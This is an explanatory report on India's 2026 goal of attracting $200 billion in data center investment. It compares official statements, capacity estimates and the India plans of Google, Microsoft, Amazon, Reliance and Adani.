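# India's $200 billion target for AI data center investment

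## What India announced in February 2026

India hopes to attract up to $200 billion of investment in data centers over the next few years and to become a global hub for artificial intelligence. A data center is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, gave the $200 billion figure to the Associated Press in an email interview on 17 February 2026, as Roy reported in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (2026). He expected the money to come from outside the government. Private companies, Indian and foreign, build, own and run most of India's data centers, and the central government pays no subsidy for setting one up, according to the ministry statement in NBM&CW's *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW*.

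Vaishnaw has run the electronics ministry since 2021 and also holds the railways and the information and broadcasting portfolios. Before politics he was an engineer, a civil servant and a manager at GE and Siemens. Some of the money he had in mind came from large Indian plans that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced in late 2025, which Roy counts toward the total. At a press briefing on the day of the interview, Vaishnaw gave a shorter period, two years, and a more ambitious aim, "to make India the data hub of the world", according to ThePrint's *India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres* (2026). Two days earlier, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had said, "We invite the whole world's data to reside in India."

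The government's pitch went beyond data centers. Vaishnaw told the Associated Press that the government already ran a shared computing facility with more than 38,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models), open to startups, researchers and public bodies. According to *India's AI Moment* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, the price is 65 rupees an hour, and the government promises to add 20,000 GPUs within weeks. The IndiaAI Mission, a public program with a budget of a little over ₹10,300 crore, funds the facility. A crore is 10 million, so the budget is about 103 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion, a small fraction of the sum Vaishnaw wants from private investors.

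He also promoted AI models trained on Indian languages, some of which, he said, rival widely used large language models at certain tasks. The press office claims that many of them outperform leading international systems on several measures, but it doesn't name the models or the tests. He pitched a long tax holiday for data centers, which the government had just announced, and AI courses at universities and online to retrain workers who fear for their office jobs.

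### The AI Impact Summit

Vaishnaw made his case during the India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February at the Bharat Mandapam convention center in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. The Press Information Bureau listed more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers. An expo ran alongside the speeches, and NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the official attendance as about 600,000.

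The Bletchley meeting was about the safety of advanced AI, but by the New Delhi summit the emphasis had moved to commerce. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a week with a lot of investment and few binding commitments, and reports that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. By the close, 88 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, had endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration. AI companies separately signed two voluntary promises, to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test them better in underrepresented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that the official outcome left out dangers discussed urgently in the corridors, including risks to children and loss of control.

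The event did much better at attracting investment. Indian conglomerates and American technology companies announced a series of large plans. The US government also had an interest in the result. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, urged countries to build their AI capability on American technology, and India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance meant to secure the supply of chips.

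### What a data center is, and what AI changes

Servers in a data center sit in racks, metal frames roughly as tall as a person. Cables bring in electricity and data. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which fans, chilled water or another system must remove before the chips fail. The Star's *India's data centre boom is straining its power grid* puts the servers' share of a data center's electricity at 41 percent and cooling's at 39 percent.

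Ordinary data centers store bank records, deliver video and run company software. AI data centers do heavier computation on GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models requires this kind of computation, which draws a lot of power. Operators pack GPUs closely because the chips working on one model constantly exchange data. This makes each rack draw more electricity and give off more heat. When air can no longer remove the heat fast enough, the operator has to pipe liquid to the chips. Surajit Chatterjee, who manages data centers at the Singaporean property group CapitaLand Investment, told the newspaper that liquid cooling had let his company go from 75 kilowatts per rack to between 110 and 120.

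The industry usually measures a data center by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), rather than by floor area. According to The Star, a 100 MW AI data center uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American households or almost 750,000 Indian ones. At the same ratio, one rack at CapitaLand's higher density uses as much electricity as 800 to 900 Indian homes.

The capacity figures may not be comparable because some sources count power for the whole site, while others count only the IT load, which is the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. If servers use 41 percent of the electricity, a site with a 100 MW supply runs about 41 MW of servers, so counting the whole site can more than double the figure. The property consultancy Savills labels its figures as IT load, but the Indian ministry gives megawatts without specifying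 the measure.

### Who builds, who rents and who pays

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud computing at very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It sells computing over the internet, using servers in buildings it owns or leases. A startup that trains a model on Google's cloud is Google's customer and may not know who owns the building where the servers are kept. A colocation company puts up a building, supplies it with electricity, cooling and network links, and rents space to tenants, such as banks, that install their own servers.

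Domestic companies, banks and telecom operators used to dominate demand for India's data centers, but hyperscalers, global content platforms and AI companies now account for more and more of the growth, according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). By the middle of 2026, buildings that serve only hyperscalers made up 36 percent of capacity, and buildings that serve both hyperscalers and other businesses made up 55 percent, according to Savills figures in Indian Infrastructure's *India's data centre capacity additions grow 59 per cent in H1 2026* (2026). Buildings for ordinary businesses alone made up 8 percent, and small "edge" sites made up the remaining 1 percent. The $200 billion target therefore depends heavily on the plans of a few very large companies, most of them American.

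### India's starting point

India had about 1.5 GW of data center capacity when Vaishnaw gave his interview. His ministry told the lower house of parliament that capacity had grown from 375 MW in 2020 to more than 1,500 MW in 2025, and gave a breakdown by city, reported in *India's data centre capacity has grown from 375 MW in 2020*. *Mumbai widens lead as India's top data centre hub, says CBRE* reports the property consultancy's own city shares for September 2025. The two breakdowns agree on Mumbai and Chennai but differ on cities with smaller shares.

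| Location | Ministry, 2025 (MW) | Ministry, share of total | CBRE, share in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai and Navi Mumbai | 790 | 52% | 53% |
| Chennai | 305 | 20% | 20% |
| Bengaluru | 182 | 12% | 7% |
| Delhi region | 76 | 5% | 10% |
| Hyderabad, Pune, Kolkata and others | 167 | 11% | about 10% |

The ministry's figure for the Delhi region is probably too low. CBRE's share works out to about 150 MW. A third consultancy, Cushman & Wakefield, counted 182 MW there at the end of 2025, up from 129 MW a year earlier, according to w.media's *Mumbai continues to dominate India's DC scene*.

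National totals also differ, though less. The ministry's city figures, which it credits to industry sources, add up to 1,520 MW, the same total that Savills gives for the end of 2025 in Free Press Journal's *India's Data Centre Capacity More Than Doubles To 387 MW IT*. CBRE's count for 2025 was higher, at 1,700 MW, according to Free Press Journal's *India Data Centre Capacity Set To Rise 30 Per Cent In 2026* (2026), and KPMG gives about 1,900 MW for the financial year that ended in March 2026. The totals differ partly because of scope. A note to the Savills figures in The Realty Today's *India's Data Centre Infrastructure Reaches 1.8 GW with Rising Global Investments* says they mostly cover buildings owned by data center operators, which would leave out many server rooms that companies keep for themselves. The official number also seems to lag. By the middle of 2026, both Savills and Cushman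 & Wakefield put India's capacity at about 1.8 GW, but in August the ministry told parliament it was about 1,575 MW, according to News Arena's *India's data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026).

The pace of building is more useful for judging the target. Savills recorded 191 MW of new IT load in 2024, 387 MW in 2025 and 258 MW in the first half of 2026, which is fast growth from a small base. KPMG estimates that the Americas hold about half of the world's 90 to 100 GW of data center capacity, and that the cluster around Ashburn, Virginia, alone has about 7 GW, roughly four times as much as all of India.

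### Why companies want to build there

The most obvious reason is the number of users. KPMG counts more than 950 million Indians online and 660 million smartphones, with average mobile data use of about 31 gigabytes per person per month. Indians also make over 630 million payments a day through UPI, the national instant payment system. The Reserve Bank of India requires companies to keep payment data in the country, so they need servers there whatever happens to AI.

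Officials often contrast this demand with India's small supply of data centers. The government's Economic Survey for 2025-26, summarized in Industrial Economist's *India hosts only about 3% of global data centres*, puts India's share of the world's data at nearly 20 percent and its share of data centers at about 3 percent. The 3 percent figure is uncertain. The survey cites an industry count of around 150 Indian data centers out of 11,000 worldwide, which is closer to 1.4 percent, while The Star's report counts about 270 Indian sites. Capacity is a better measure than the number of buildings, and KPMG's estimate that India has 2 to 3 percent of global capacity is consistent with its own totals, though they fall at the low end of that range. On any of these figures, India's share of data centers is far below its share of data, which supports building more capacity in India to serve Indians.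 To become the data hub of the world, India would also need foreign customers, who could put their work elsewhere.

Those customers would reach India through submarine cables, the fiber-optic lines on the seabed that carry nearly all internet traffic between continents. KPMG counts 17 international cables and 14 landing stations in India, about 1 percent of the world's stations. The ministry told parliament that telecom companies are bringing four more cable systems into service and have applied to build another three. Cables also largely explain where data centers are built. Many cables come ashore in Mumbai and Chennai, and a server near the landing point responds to distant users sooner. Training an AI model is less sensitive to such delays than a payment or a web search, and Chatterjee expects some of that work to move to bigger, cheaper plots outside the cities, where good fiber links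 now exist.

Data centers are also cheap to build in India. In KPMG's comparison of ten cities, construction costs $6.60 per watt in Mumbai and $6.50 in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, against $14.50 in Singapore and $15.20 in Tokyo. Only Shanghai is cheaper. At the Mumbai price, a one-gigawatt data center costs $6.6 billion, including power and cooling equipment but not chips. Electricity costs about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in Mumbai, 12 in Singapore and 15 in Tokyo. KPMG, which sells advice to the industry, calls India's power among the most affordable in the world, but electricity is cheaper in Riyadh, Melbourne and Abu Dhabi in the same comparison.

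Soon afterward, the crisis in the Middle East also made the Gulf less attractive to data center investors. Sunil Gupta, who heads the Indian operator Yotta Data Services, said that inquiries about Indian sites had risen sharply since March 2026 as companies looked to spread their risk. Each request was for 200 to 500 MW. Gupta has capacity to sell, and inquiries don't commit companies to buy it, but a single 500 MW request would exceed all the capacity India added in 2025.

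## What the $200 billion figure counts

In 2026 Indian ministers used $200 billion as a forecast, as a hope and as a count of promises that companies had already made. Their statements also varied in scope, from data centers alone to the whole AI industry, and in period, from a few months to eight years. An investment of $200 billion averages $100 billion a year over two years but only $25 billion a year over eight. The table lists the main official statements in order.

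| Date in 2026 | Speaker or document | Sum | Scope | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Vaishnaw, on the budget | Up to $200bn | Data centers | None given | Forecast |
| 7 February | Vaishnaw, at a Qualcomm event | Over $200bn | Data centers | "Coming months" | Forecast |
| 14 February | Government note | Nearly $70bn, plus $90bn | Data centers | None given | Tally |
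| 17 February | Vaishnaw, to the Associated Press | Up to $200bn | Data centers | "Next few years" | Target |
| 17 February | Vaishnaw, at a press briefing | Over $200bn | All of AI | Two years | Target |
| 17 February | Vaishnaw, at a student hackathon | Up to $200bn, plus $17bn of venture capital | Infrastructure | None given | Tally |
| 20 February | Vaishnaw, as the summit ended | Over $250bn, plus about $20bn of venture capital | Infrastructure | None given | Tally |
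| 2 March | Official statement | Over $200bn | All of AI | None given | Forecast |
| Late August | Goyal, in Japan | About $200bn | Hyperscalers' plans | None given | Tally |
| 1–2 September | Goyal and his ministry | Around $200bn | Data centers | None given | Forecast |
| 26 October | Goyal, in The Hague | About $200bn | Data centers | Seven to eight years | Forecast |

### The budget and the weeks after it

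In January Vaishnaw was still citing smaller numbers. He told CNBC TV18 in Davos that India had secured commitments of $70 billion and would probably get another $50 to $80 billion over the next 12 months, according to Analytics India Magazine's *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026*. The article also lists three recent pledges: $15 billion from Google, more than $20 billion from Microsoft and $35 billion from Amazon. These total just over $70 billion, so Vaishnaw's $70 billion may have included little else.

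The $200 billion figure dates from the budget of 1 February, when the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services to the world from Indian data centers. "It will bring in investment up to $200 billion," Vaishnaw said that day, according to Outlook Business' *Budget 2026–27* (2026). His forecast covered only the effect of the tax holiday, and it was generous. *Why Union Budget 2026's data centre tax holiday* (Agarwal, 2026) reported a day later that experts thought the measure could unlock $70 to $100 billion.

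He also gave figures for investment already in progress, but official accounts of them soon differed. On 1 February, according to Mathew (2026), he said that the sector had received proposals worth $90 billion, of which $70 billion had started moving into construction. Six days later, he said at an event held by the chip company Qualcomm that India had commitments of $70 billion. The news agency report *India's Data Centre Boom* quotes him as adding, "If we add the other announcements, the total is about 90 billion dollars." In both versions, the $90 billion includes the $70 billion.

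The government's background note of 14 February, *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), lists nearly $70 billion in investment under way and "an additional" $90 billion in announced projects, for a total of nearly $160 billion. NDTV's *Over $200 Billion In AI-Related Investment In 2 Years*, based on an interview with Vaishnaw around the time of the summit, also treats the two sums as separate and counts both toward the $200 billion.

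The lower total, $90 billion, is more likely to be right because it is based on the minister's quoted words and fits what he had said in Davos. For the higher total, $160 billion, to be right, companies would have had to announce $90 billion of new projects within weeks of his forecast of $50 to $80 billion for the whole coming year. If the lower total is right, India still needed another $110 billion in early February to reach its target, rather than $40 billion.

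### Several meanings in one day

Vaishnaw mentioned the figure several times on 17 February, and what it covered changed with the audience. In the Associated Press interview, it covered only data centers. ThePrint also described the two-year sum from his press briefing as data center investment, but the words it quotes refer to investment in "all five layers of the AI stack". Vaishnaw uses this to mean energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and data centers belong to just one of these layers.

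Other accounts of Vaishnaw's remarks that week also use the wider scope. The Press Information Bureau wrote that more than $200 billion was likely to flow into India's "AI ecosystem" within two years. Zee Business' *AI Mission 2.0 in pipeline, $200+ billion AI investment expected* puts the figure at up to $200 billion over two to three years. In the remarks published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, he calls the sum an "investment opportunity", which is not a commitment by anyone to invest.

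At a student hackathon the same day, he spoke as if companies had already promised the money. Business Today (2026) reported him saying that India had received commitments of up to $200 billion for infrastructure and about $17 billion of venture capital. The venture capital is for startups, AI models and applications, according to Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*, so it doesn't pay for data centers.

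That claim is hard to reconcile with announcements later that week. On 19 February the conglomerate Reliance Industries announced a $110 billion plan. If companies had already promised $200 billion two days earlier, Reliance's plan should have taken the total past $300 billion. But on 20 February Vaishnaw put infrastructure pledges at just over $250 billion, with about $20 billion more in venture capital and other funding for advanced technology startups, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026). He may have known about Reliance's plan in advance and included it in the $200 billion. It is also possible that the first figure was never a sum of pledges, since at the hackathon he also called it "the level of interest the world has".

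The $250 billion covers data centers, computing capacity, digital connectivity and power systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit*. Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026) quotes the minister's total but also gives its own lower total of more than $200 billion, including Reliance.

The official statement of 2 March went back to over $200 billion. It described the money as expected, and spread it across infrastructure, foundation models, hardware and applications, according to The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026). So within ten days the number had fallen while the scope had widened. The statement is still useful because it names investors and sums:

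- Reliance, $110 billion over seven years
- the Adani Group, another Indian conglomerate, $100 billion by 2035
- Google, $15 billion
- Lightspeed Venture Partners, $10 billion
- General Catalyst, $5 billion over five years

Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) reports a total of $240 billion, which matches the sum of the five amounts. The last two investors are American venture capital firms. Without them, the total is $225 billion, at least $25 billion less than the infrastructure total Vaishnaw had announced.

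### Goyal's versions

Piyush Goyal, the commerce and industry minister, also used the figure in August, when he told Japan's economy minister, "We already have a commitment of about USD 200 billion from large hyperscalers," according to The New Indian Express' *Goyal pitches India as data centre hub during Japan visit* (2026). The article then lists plans that companies announced between October and December 2025: $15 billion from Google, $17.5 billion from Microsoft, $35 billion from Amazon and $11 billion from Digital Connexion, a data center operator. These add up to $78.5 billion, well under half of Goyal's figure. Including Reliance and Adani could bring the total to $200 billion, but they are Indian conglomerates, and Goyal had said that the hyperscalers came "from across the world".

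A week later, he was more careful about what companies had promised. After meeting with the industry on 1 September, he said, "Nothing less than USD 200 billion can be seen coming" (Telangana Today, *India can attract at least USD 200 billion into data centres*, 2026). His ministry's account, in Bombay Chamber's *Union Minister of Commerce & Industry Shri Piyush Goyal Chairs CEO Roundtable*, describes the money as "potentially coming" and says the government expects investment to reach around $200 billion. IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India's data centre industry* (2026) also presents the figure as an expectation. These accounts no longer use the word "commitment" and give no timetable.

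An executive at the property consultancy JLL who attended the talks said that the government was "targeting" $200 billion, according to Indian Infrastructure's *India’s data centre sector eyes $800 billion opportunity*. The same article says the minister cited an investment opportunity of $700 to $800 billion, but it gives no period for that figure. For comparison, the consultancy Deloitte projects about $800 billion of data center investment in the whole Asia-Pacific region by 2030, according to the German broadcaster DW.

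Goyal gave a timeframe for the $200 billion at a business forum in The Hague on 26 October. EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026) notes that Moneycontrol reported it as seven to eight years and NDTV Profit as eight. That is about four times the two years Vaishnaw had allowed in February. EconoTimes also notes that the government has not explained whether the $70 billion and $90 billion from February are part of the $200 billion.

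### Adding up the company plans

The companies' pledges are a better guide than the ministers' totals. Five companies pledged most of the money, and each gave a period for its spending. The table spreads each pledge evenly over that period.

| Company | Pledge | Period | Years assumed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $109.8bn | Seven years | 7 | $15.7bn |
| Adani | $100bn | By 2035 | 10 | $10.0bn |
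| Amazon | $35bn | By 2030 | 5 | $7.0bn |
| Microsoft | $17.5bn | Four years | 4 | $4.4bn |
| Google | $15bn | Five years | 5 | $3.0bn |
| **Total** | **$277.3bn** | | | **$40.1bn** |

The calculation counts the final year of each plan as a full year. It also assumes that every company starts at the beginning of 2026 and spends all the money it promised in equal yearly amounts. The five would then spend about $80 billion in the first two years, 40 percent of the target. Microsoft's plan ends after four years, so the total would be about $196 billion after five and would pass $200 billion early in 2031.

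Even if all five companies deliver their pledges in full and on time, meeting the target in two years, Vaishnaw's version, would take another $120 billion from other investors by early 2028. The pledges would be enough to reach the target in "the next few years" if that means five. Goyal's longer period would require only about four fifths of what the companies have promised, since on the same assumptions they would have spent $247 billion after seven years and $257 billion after eight.

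The plans imply an average of $40 billion a year, but spending will probably be lower in the early years. Companies must find land and power before they can build, and they buy most of their servers only once there is a building to put them in. Spending would also have to rise well above India's recent pace. At KPMG's figure for Mumbai of $6.6 billion per gigawatt, the 387 MW that India added in 2025 would cost about $2.6 billion to build, although chips would add a lot to this.

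### What could inflate the total

The clearest problem with the $200 billion figure is Amazon's $35 billion, which, according to Roy, the company committed to expanding its business in India, with AI as one focus. That business includes a large online store with warehouses and deliveries, so an unknown part of the money has nothing to do with data centers.

Adani's $100 billion pledge and Google's $15 billion pledge may include some of the same construction, because Adani is a partner in the Visakhapatnam project on which Google plans to spend its money. The overlap is at most $15 billion, and it is zero if Adani's pledge excludes work on that site.

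Leaving out all of Amazon's money and the full $15 billion gives a low estimate of $227 billion in total, or about $30 billion a year, with $60 billion in the first two years and $146 billion in the first five. The true figure is probably between this and the first calculation, since Amazon will certainly spend part of its money on data centers.

The government's list of summit pledges includes Google's $15 billion, which Google first announced in October 2025, four months before the summit. Adding the summit total to the plans from late 2025 would therefore count it twice. Ministers also sometimes include related industries. On 1 February Vaishnaw talked about factories for AI servers and chips that would follow the data centers, though a server factory adds no data center capacity. The statement of 2 March put hardware and applications in the same total as infrastructure.

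The five-company sum leaves out Digital Connexion's $11 billion and any investment from the Tata Group, a third Indian conglomerate. Tata announced a partnership with OpenAI to build up data centers for AI, but the accounts of the 2 March statement give no sum for it. The total would also be higher with Analytics India Magazine's figure for Microsoft, which is larger than the one in the table. These additions are small next to the pledges from Reliance and Adani, which make up three quarters of the $277 billion.

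### How large $200 billion is

A KPMG forecast indicates that the target must cover much more than buildings. In a December 2025 report that ThePrint cites, KPMG wrote that analysts expected India's data center capacity to grow from over 1 GW to more than 8 GW by 2030, which should generate over $30 billion of capital spending. That is $4 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt, less than KPMG's own construction cost for Mumbai, so the estimate almost certainly excludes chips. At the Mumbai cost, $200 billion would build about 30 GW, nearly four times what those analysts expected. The target makes more sense if much of the money goes to servers, power plants and the other layers of Vaishnaw's stack, but this is hard to check because ministers haven't said how many gigawatts the target covers.

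Attracting $200 billion in two years would be ambitious by international standards. Companies announced more than $270 billion of data center projects worldwide in 2025, according to UN trade agency figures in the Press Information Bureau's note of 14 February. That was over a fifth of the value of all greenfield projects, which are built from scratch. To meet the two-year timeline, India would need $100 billion a year, more than a third of the 2025 data center total. Over eight years, it would need about a tenth of that total each year. The comparison is rough because the agency normally counts only cross-border investment, which would exclude what Reliance and Adani spend at home.

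These sums are modest for the American companies. The three that Roy names, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, have together promised $67.5 billion, about a third of the $200 billion. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of about $200 billion that year across all its businesses and countries. Its Indian pledge averages $7 billion a year, or 3.5 percent of that expected spending.

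## What Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised

Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced plans for India within two months of each other in late 2025. The three sums cover very different things, though ministers and newspapers often add them together. Google's $15 billion is for a single project. Microsoft's $17.5 billion is closer to a four-year budget for its Indian business, and Amazon's $35 billion includes warehouses and deliveries. By December 2026, Microsoft had opened a large new site and Google was building one.

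### Google

On 14 October 2025, Google announced that it would invest about $15 billion between 2026 and 2030 in an "AI hub" in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the southeastern state of Andhra Pradesh (Google, 2025). The money is for data centers with a capacity of about 1 GW, several submarine cables, and new power lines, clean energy and storage. AFP's *Power, water, jobs* (2026) reports that the hub will be Google's biggest outside the United States and that it has met resistance from residents.

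The plan seems to have grown out of a smaller one. In July 2025, state government sources described a 1 GW data center in the same city that would cost $6 billion, including $2 billion for renewable power, according to Reuters' *Google to invest $6 billion in southern India data centre, sources say*. The two sums almost certainly refer to the same project, so they shouldn't be added together. The $6 billion probably excluded servers, because the $4 billion for the data center itself is less than the $6.5 billion that the buildings, power and cooling equipment for 1 GW would cost at KPMG's construction cost for Visakhapatnam.

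Google's Indian partners are AdaniConneX, a data center joint venture of the Adani Group, and Nxtra, which belongs to the telecom company Bharti Airtel. They will lead the construction of the buildings, according to Google (2026), and Airtel will also provide fiber links and a cable landing station. In November 2025, an Adani executive said the group planned to invest up to $5 billion in the project, Reuters reported in *India's Adani seeks up to $5 billion investment in Google data center* (2025). This may be part of Google's $15 billion or come on top of it. Either way, $5 billion would pay for most of the construction at KPMG's price, so Google could spend more on servers and cables. Adani's figure also suggests that its pledge and Google's overlap by at most $5 billion, rather than the full $15 billion.

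Vaishnaw said that three submarine cables would land in Visakhapatnam. Alexander Smith, who works on Google's infrastructure in the Asia-Pacific region, said in Business Standard's *Google eyes first phase of Vizag AI hub by 2028* (2026) that the company wants direct links to Singapore, Australia, West Asia and Europe, with onward connections to the United States. The new landing area would give traffic another route if the cables near Mumbai or Chennai were damaged.

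Google broke ground on 28 April 2026 and plans three campuses. In late August, Smith said he hoped to finish building the first phase within 24 to 30 months (between August 2028 and February 2029) and start operations soon afterward. He also said he expected it to open in late 2028, which would require finishing in the faster half of that range. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, has set the inauguration for 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026). That is slightly before the earliest date Smith gave for finishing construction.

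The rest of the hub will take longer. Smith expects all phases to be running within five years, by about mid-2031, which is after the period in which Google promised to spend the $15 billion. He said that the first building is often the slowest and most expensive, and that the pace afterward depends on what Google learns from it. Even if everything goes to plan, none of this capacity will be in use by February 2028, when Vaishnaw's two-year period ends.

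*Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes several additions that Google and the state government announced on 1 December 2026. Google will set up a plant in Visakhapatnam that will assemble complete racks of AI hardware, including accelerators (chips specialized for AI), cooling and networking equipment, but will not make chips. The company had been looking at making servers in India since at least May, according to *Google expands AI infrastructure in India with $15 billion Visakhapatnam hub* (Cygnus, 2026). Racks are heavy and full of delicate equipment, so assembling them near the data centers could save time and trouble.

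Google is also working with EcoBox on a logistics hub, where it will store equipment and distribute it across the region. Other companies will be able to use the site. This plan was partly known before the announcement, because the state had set aside 91 acres for a logistics park in July, with about 1.9 million square feet of planned floor space (Peri, 2026, *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park*). Google has agreed to pay the full cost of dedicated transmission lines to the hub, and it will fund batteries for the local grid under a new three-year program.

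### Microsoft

In December 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India from 2026 to 2029, its largest investment in Asia. This is in addition to the $3 billion it announced in January 2025 and expected to spend by the end of 2026. The two pledges total $20.5 billion, so some accounts credit Microsoft with more than $20 billion.

Microsoft's $17.5 billion pledge covers cloud and AI infrastructure, training programs and "ongoing operations", but the company gave no breakdown. The operations include its workforce of more than 22,000 people in India, many of whom develop products sold worldwide. If each employee cost $50,000 a year, which is only a guess, they would cost $4.4 billion over four years, a quarter of the pledge. The amount left for data centers is probably well below $17.5 billion.

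Microsoft's main project is a new cloud region in Hyderabad, a technology center in southern India. A cloud region is a group of data centers that work together to serve customers. The Hyderabad region has three availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network, so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others. Microsoft opened the region to customers on 6 August 2026, on schedule (Microsoft, 2026), and formally launched it on 21 September, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Expands India Footprint With New Hyderabad Cloud Region* (2026).

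Microsoft says the new region will be its largest in India, covering about as much ground as two Eden Gardens, the cricket stadium in Kolkata. Without a figure in megawatts, it's hard to say how much the region adds to India's capacity. Microsoft has offered cloud services from regions in Pune, Chennai and Mumbai since September 2015, and it plans to enlarge those too. It also operates two data centers with Jio, the telecom and digital business of Reliance.

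Microsoft opened its Hyderabad cloud region to customers eight months after pledging $17.5 billion in December 2025. Google expects to need more than two years to build its first phase, so construction in Hyderabad must have been well advanced when Microsoft made the pledge, and Microsoft had probably paid for much of it from earlier budgets. The Next Web's *Microsoft brings its fourth Indian cloud region online in Hyderabad* (2026) calls the opening the first delivery against the $17.5 billion, which gives the pledge too much credit. The opening is good evidence that Microsoft can finish a large Indian site on time, but weak evidence of how much of the $17.5 billion it has spent. The Next Web also reports that some of Microsoft's cloud services weren't available in Hyderabad at launch and will arrive later.

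### Amazon

Amazon's pledge is the largest of the three and the hardest to connect to data centers. Amazon (2025) announced on 10 December that it would invest more than $35 billion "across all its businesses in India through 2030". It listed AI, logistics, support for small businesses and job creation among its priorities, but did not name any data center sites or Indian construction partners, or specify an amount of computing capacity.

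Amazon also defines investment broadly. It said it had already invested nearly $40 billion in India, but that figure, from a report by the consultancy Keystone Strategy, includes employees' pay. If Amazon counts the new $35 billion the same way, much of it could be wages for warehouse, delivery and office staff.

Amazon (2025) gave a better figure for data centers six days earlier, on 4 December, when it said it was "on track to invest $12.7 billion in local cloud and AI infrastructure". Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's Nadella to Arrive in India as AI Battle Heats Up* (2025) gives the deadline as the end of the decade. "On track" implies that the plan was already under way, so this wasn't new money. Amazon didn't explain how the two sums relate, but the $35 billion covers all its businesses, so it probably includes the $12.7 billion. In that case, cloud and AI infrastructure makes up a little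 over a third of the pledge, and about $22 billion is for everything else. The share would be lower if Amazon had spent some of the $12.7 billion before 2026, and higher if the $35 billion also includes new cloud projects.

In April 2026 Amazon (2026) said it would spend more than ₹2,800 crore, about $300 million, on the safety and well-being of its workers and on its delivery network, including deliveries within minutes. Amazon counts this money as part of the $35 billion, so it is one example of what "everything else" covers.

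### How much of the money is for data centers

| Company | Pledge | Period | Part for cloud and AI infrastructure | Indian partners | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $15bn | 2026–2030 | Nearly all, including cables and power | AdaniConneX, Nxtra | Construction began in April 2026; first phase due in 2028 |
| Microsoft | $17.5bn | 2026–2029 | Unknown; the total includes staff and training | Jio, for two existing data centers | Hyderabad region opened in August 2026 |
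| Amazon | Over $35bn | Through 2030 | Probably about $12.7bn | None named | "On track" in December 2025 |

With Amazon's smaller figure, the three pledges total about $45 billion instead of $67.5 billion. This is less than a quarter of the $200 billion target, and it still includes all of Microsoft's pledge, some of which is for pay and training.

The new details also narrow the range for the five largest pledges, those of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Reliance and Adani, which total $277 billion. Amazon probably intends $22 billion of that for other businesses, which leaves $255 billion, or $250 billion if Google and Adani both counted Adani's $5 billion for the Google project. Both figures are well above the low estimate of $227 billion, which left out Amazon altogether. Reliance and Adani account for far more of either figure than the American companies do.

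In December 2025, Bloomberg Law also listed OpenAI among the foreign companies planning to invest in India. OpenAI has since announced its partnership with Tata.

### Why these companies want servers in India

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are probably investing mainly because of the Indian market, where all three already do business. Puneet Chandok, Microsoft's head for India and South Asia, said in May 2026 that there was "massive demand" for the Azure cloud service and for Copilot, an AI assistant that costs $30 a month, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Says Its Biggest Data Centre in India Will Be Operational*. In August Microsoft said that four large Indian technology services companies, Infosys, TCS, Wipro and LTM, had together signed up for more than 400,000 Copilot subscriptions.

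Copilot sales in India are still small next to Microsoft's planned spending. At the full price, 400,000 subscriptions would bring in $144 million a year, while Microsoft's pledge averages $4.4 billion a year. Copilot is only one product, and Microsoft also reports "strong double-digit growth" in India for Azure, but gives no sales figures. The company is clearly building for customers it expects to have later. In a comment that Microsoft published with its announcement, the research firm IDC forecasts that spending on public cloud services in India will grow by about 22 percent a year, reaching $45.7 billion a year by 2030. If that is right, there will be plenty of business, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon will have to compete for it with each other and with Indian providers.

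Google needs the capacity for its own products as well as for cloud customers. Smith told Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*, that the hub will support Search, Maps, YouTube and the Gemini AI models. Google and the Aravind Eye Hospital already use an AI system to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and Smith said that expanding it to hundreds of hospitals would require more local computing. He also cited Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds language tools with Google's Gemma models.

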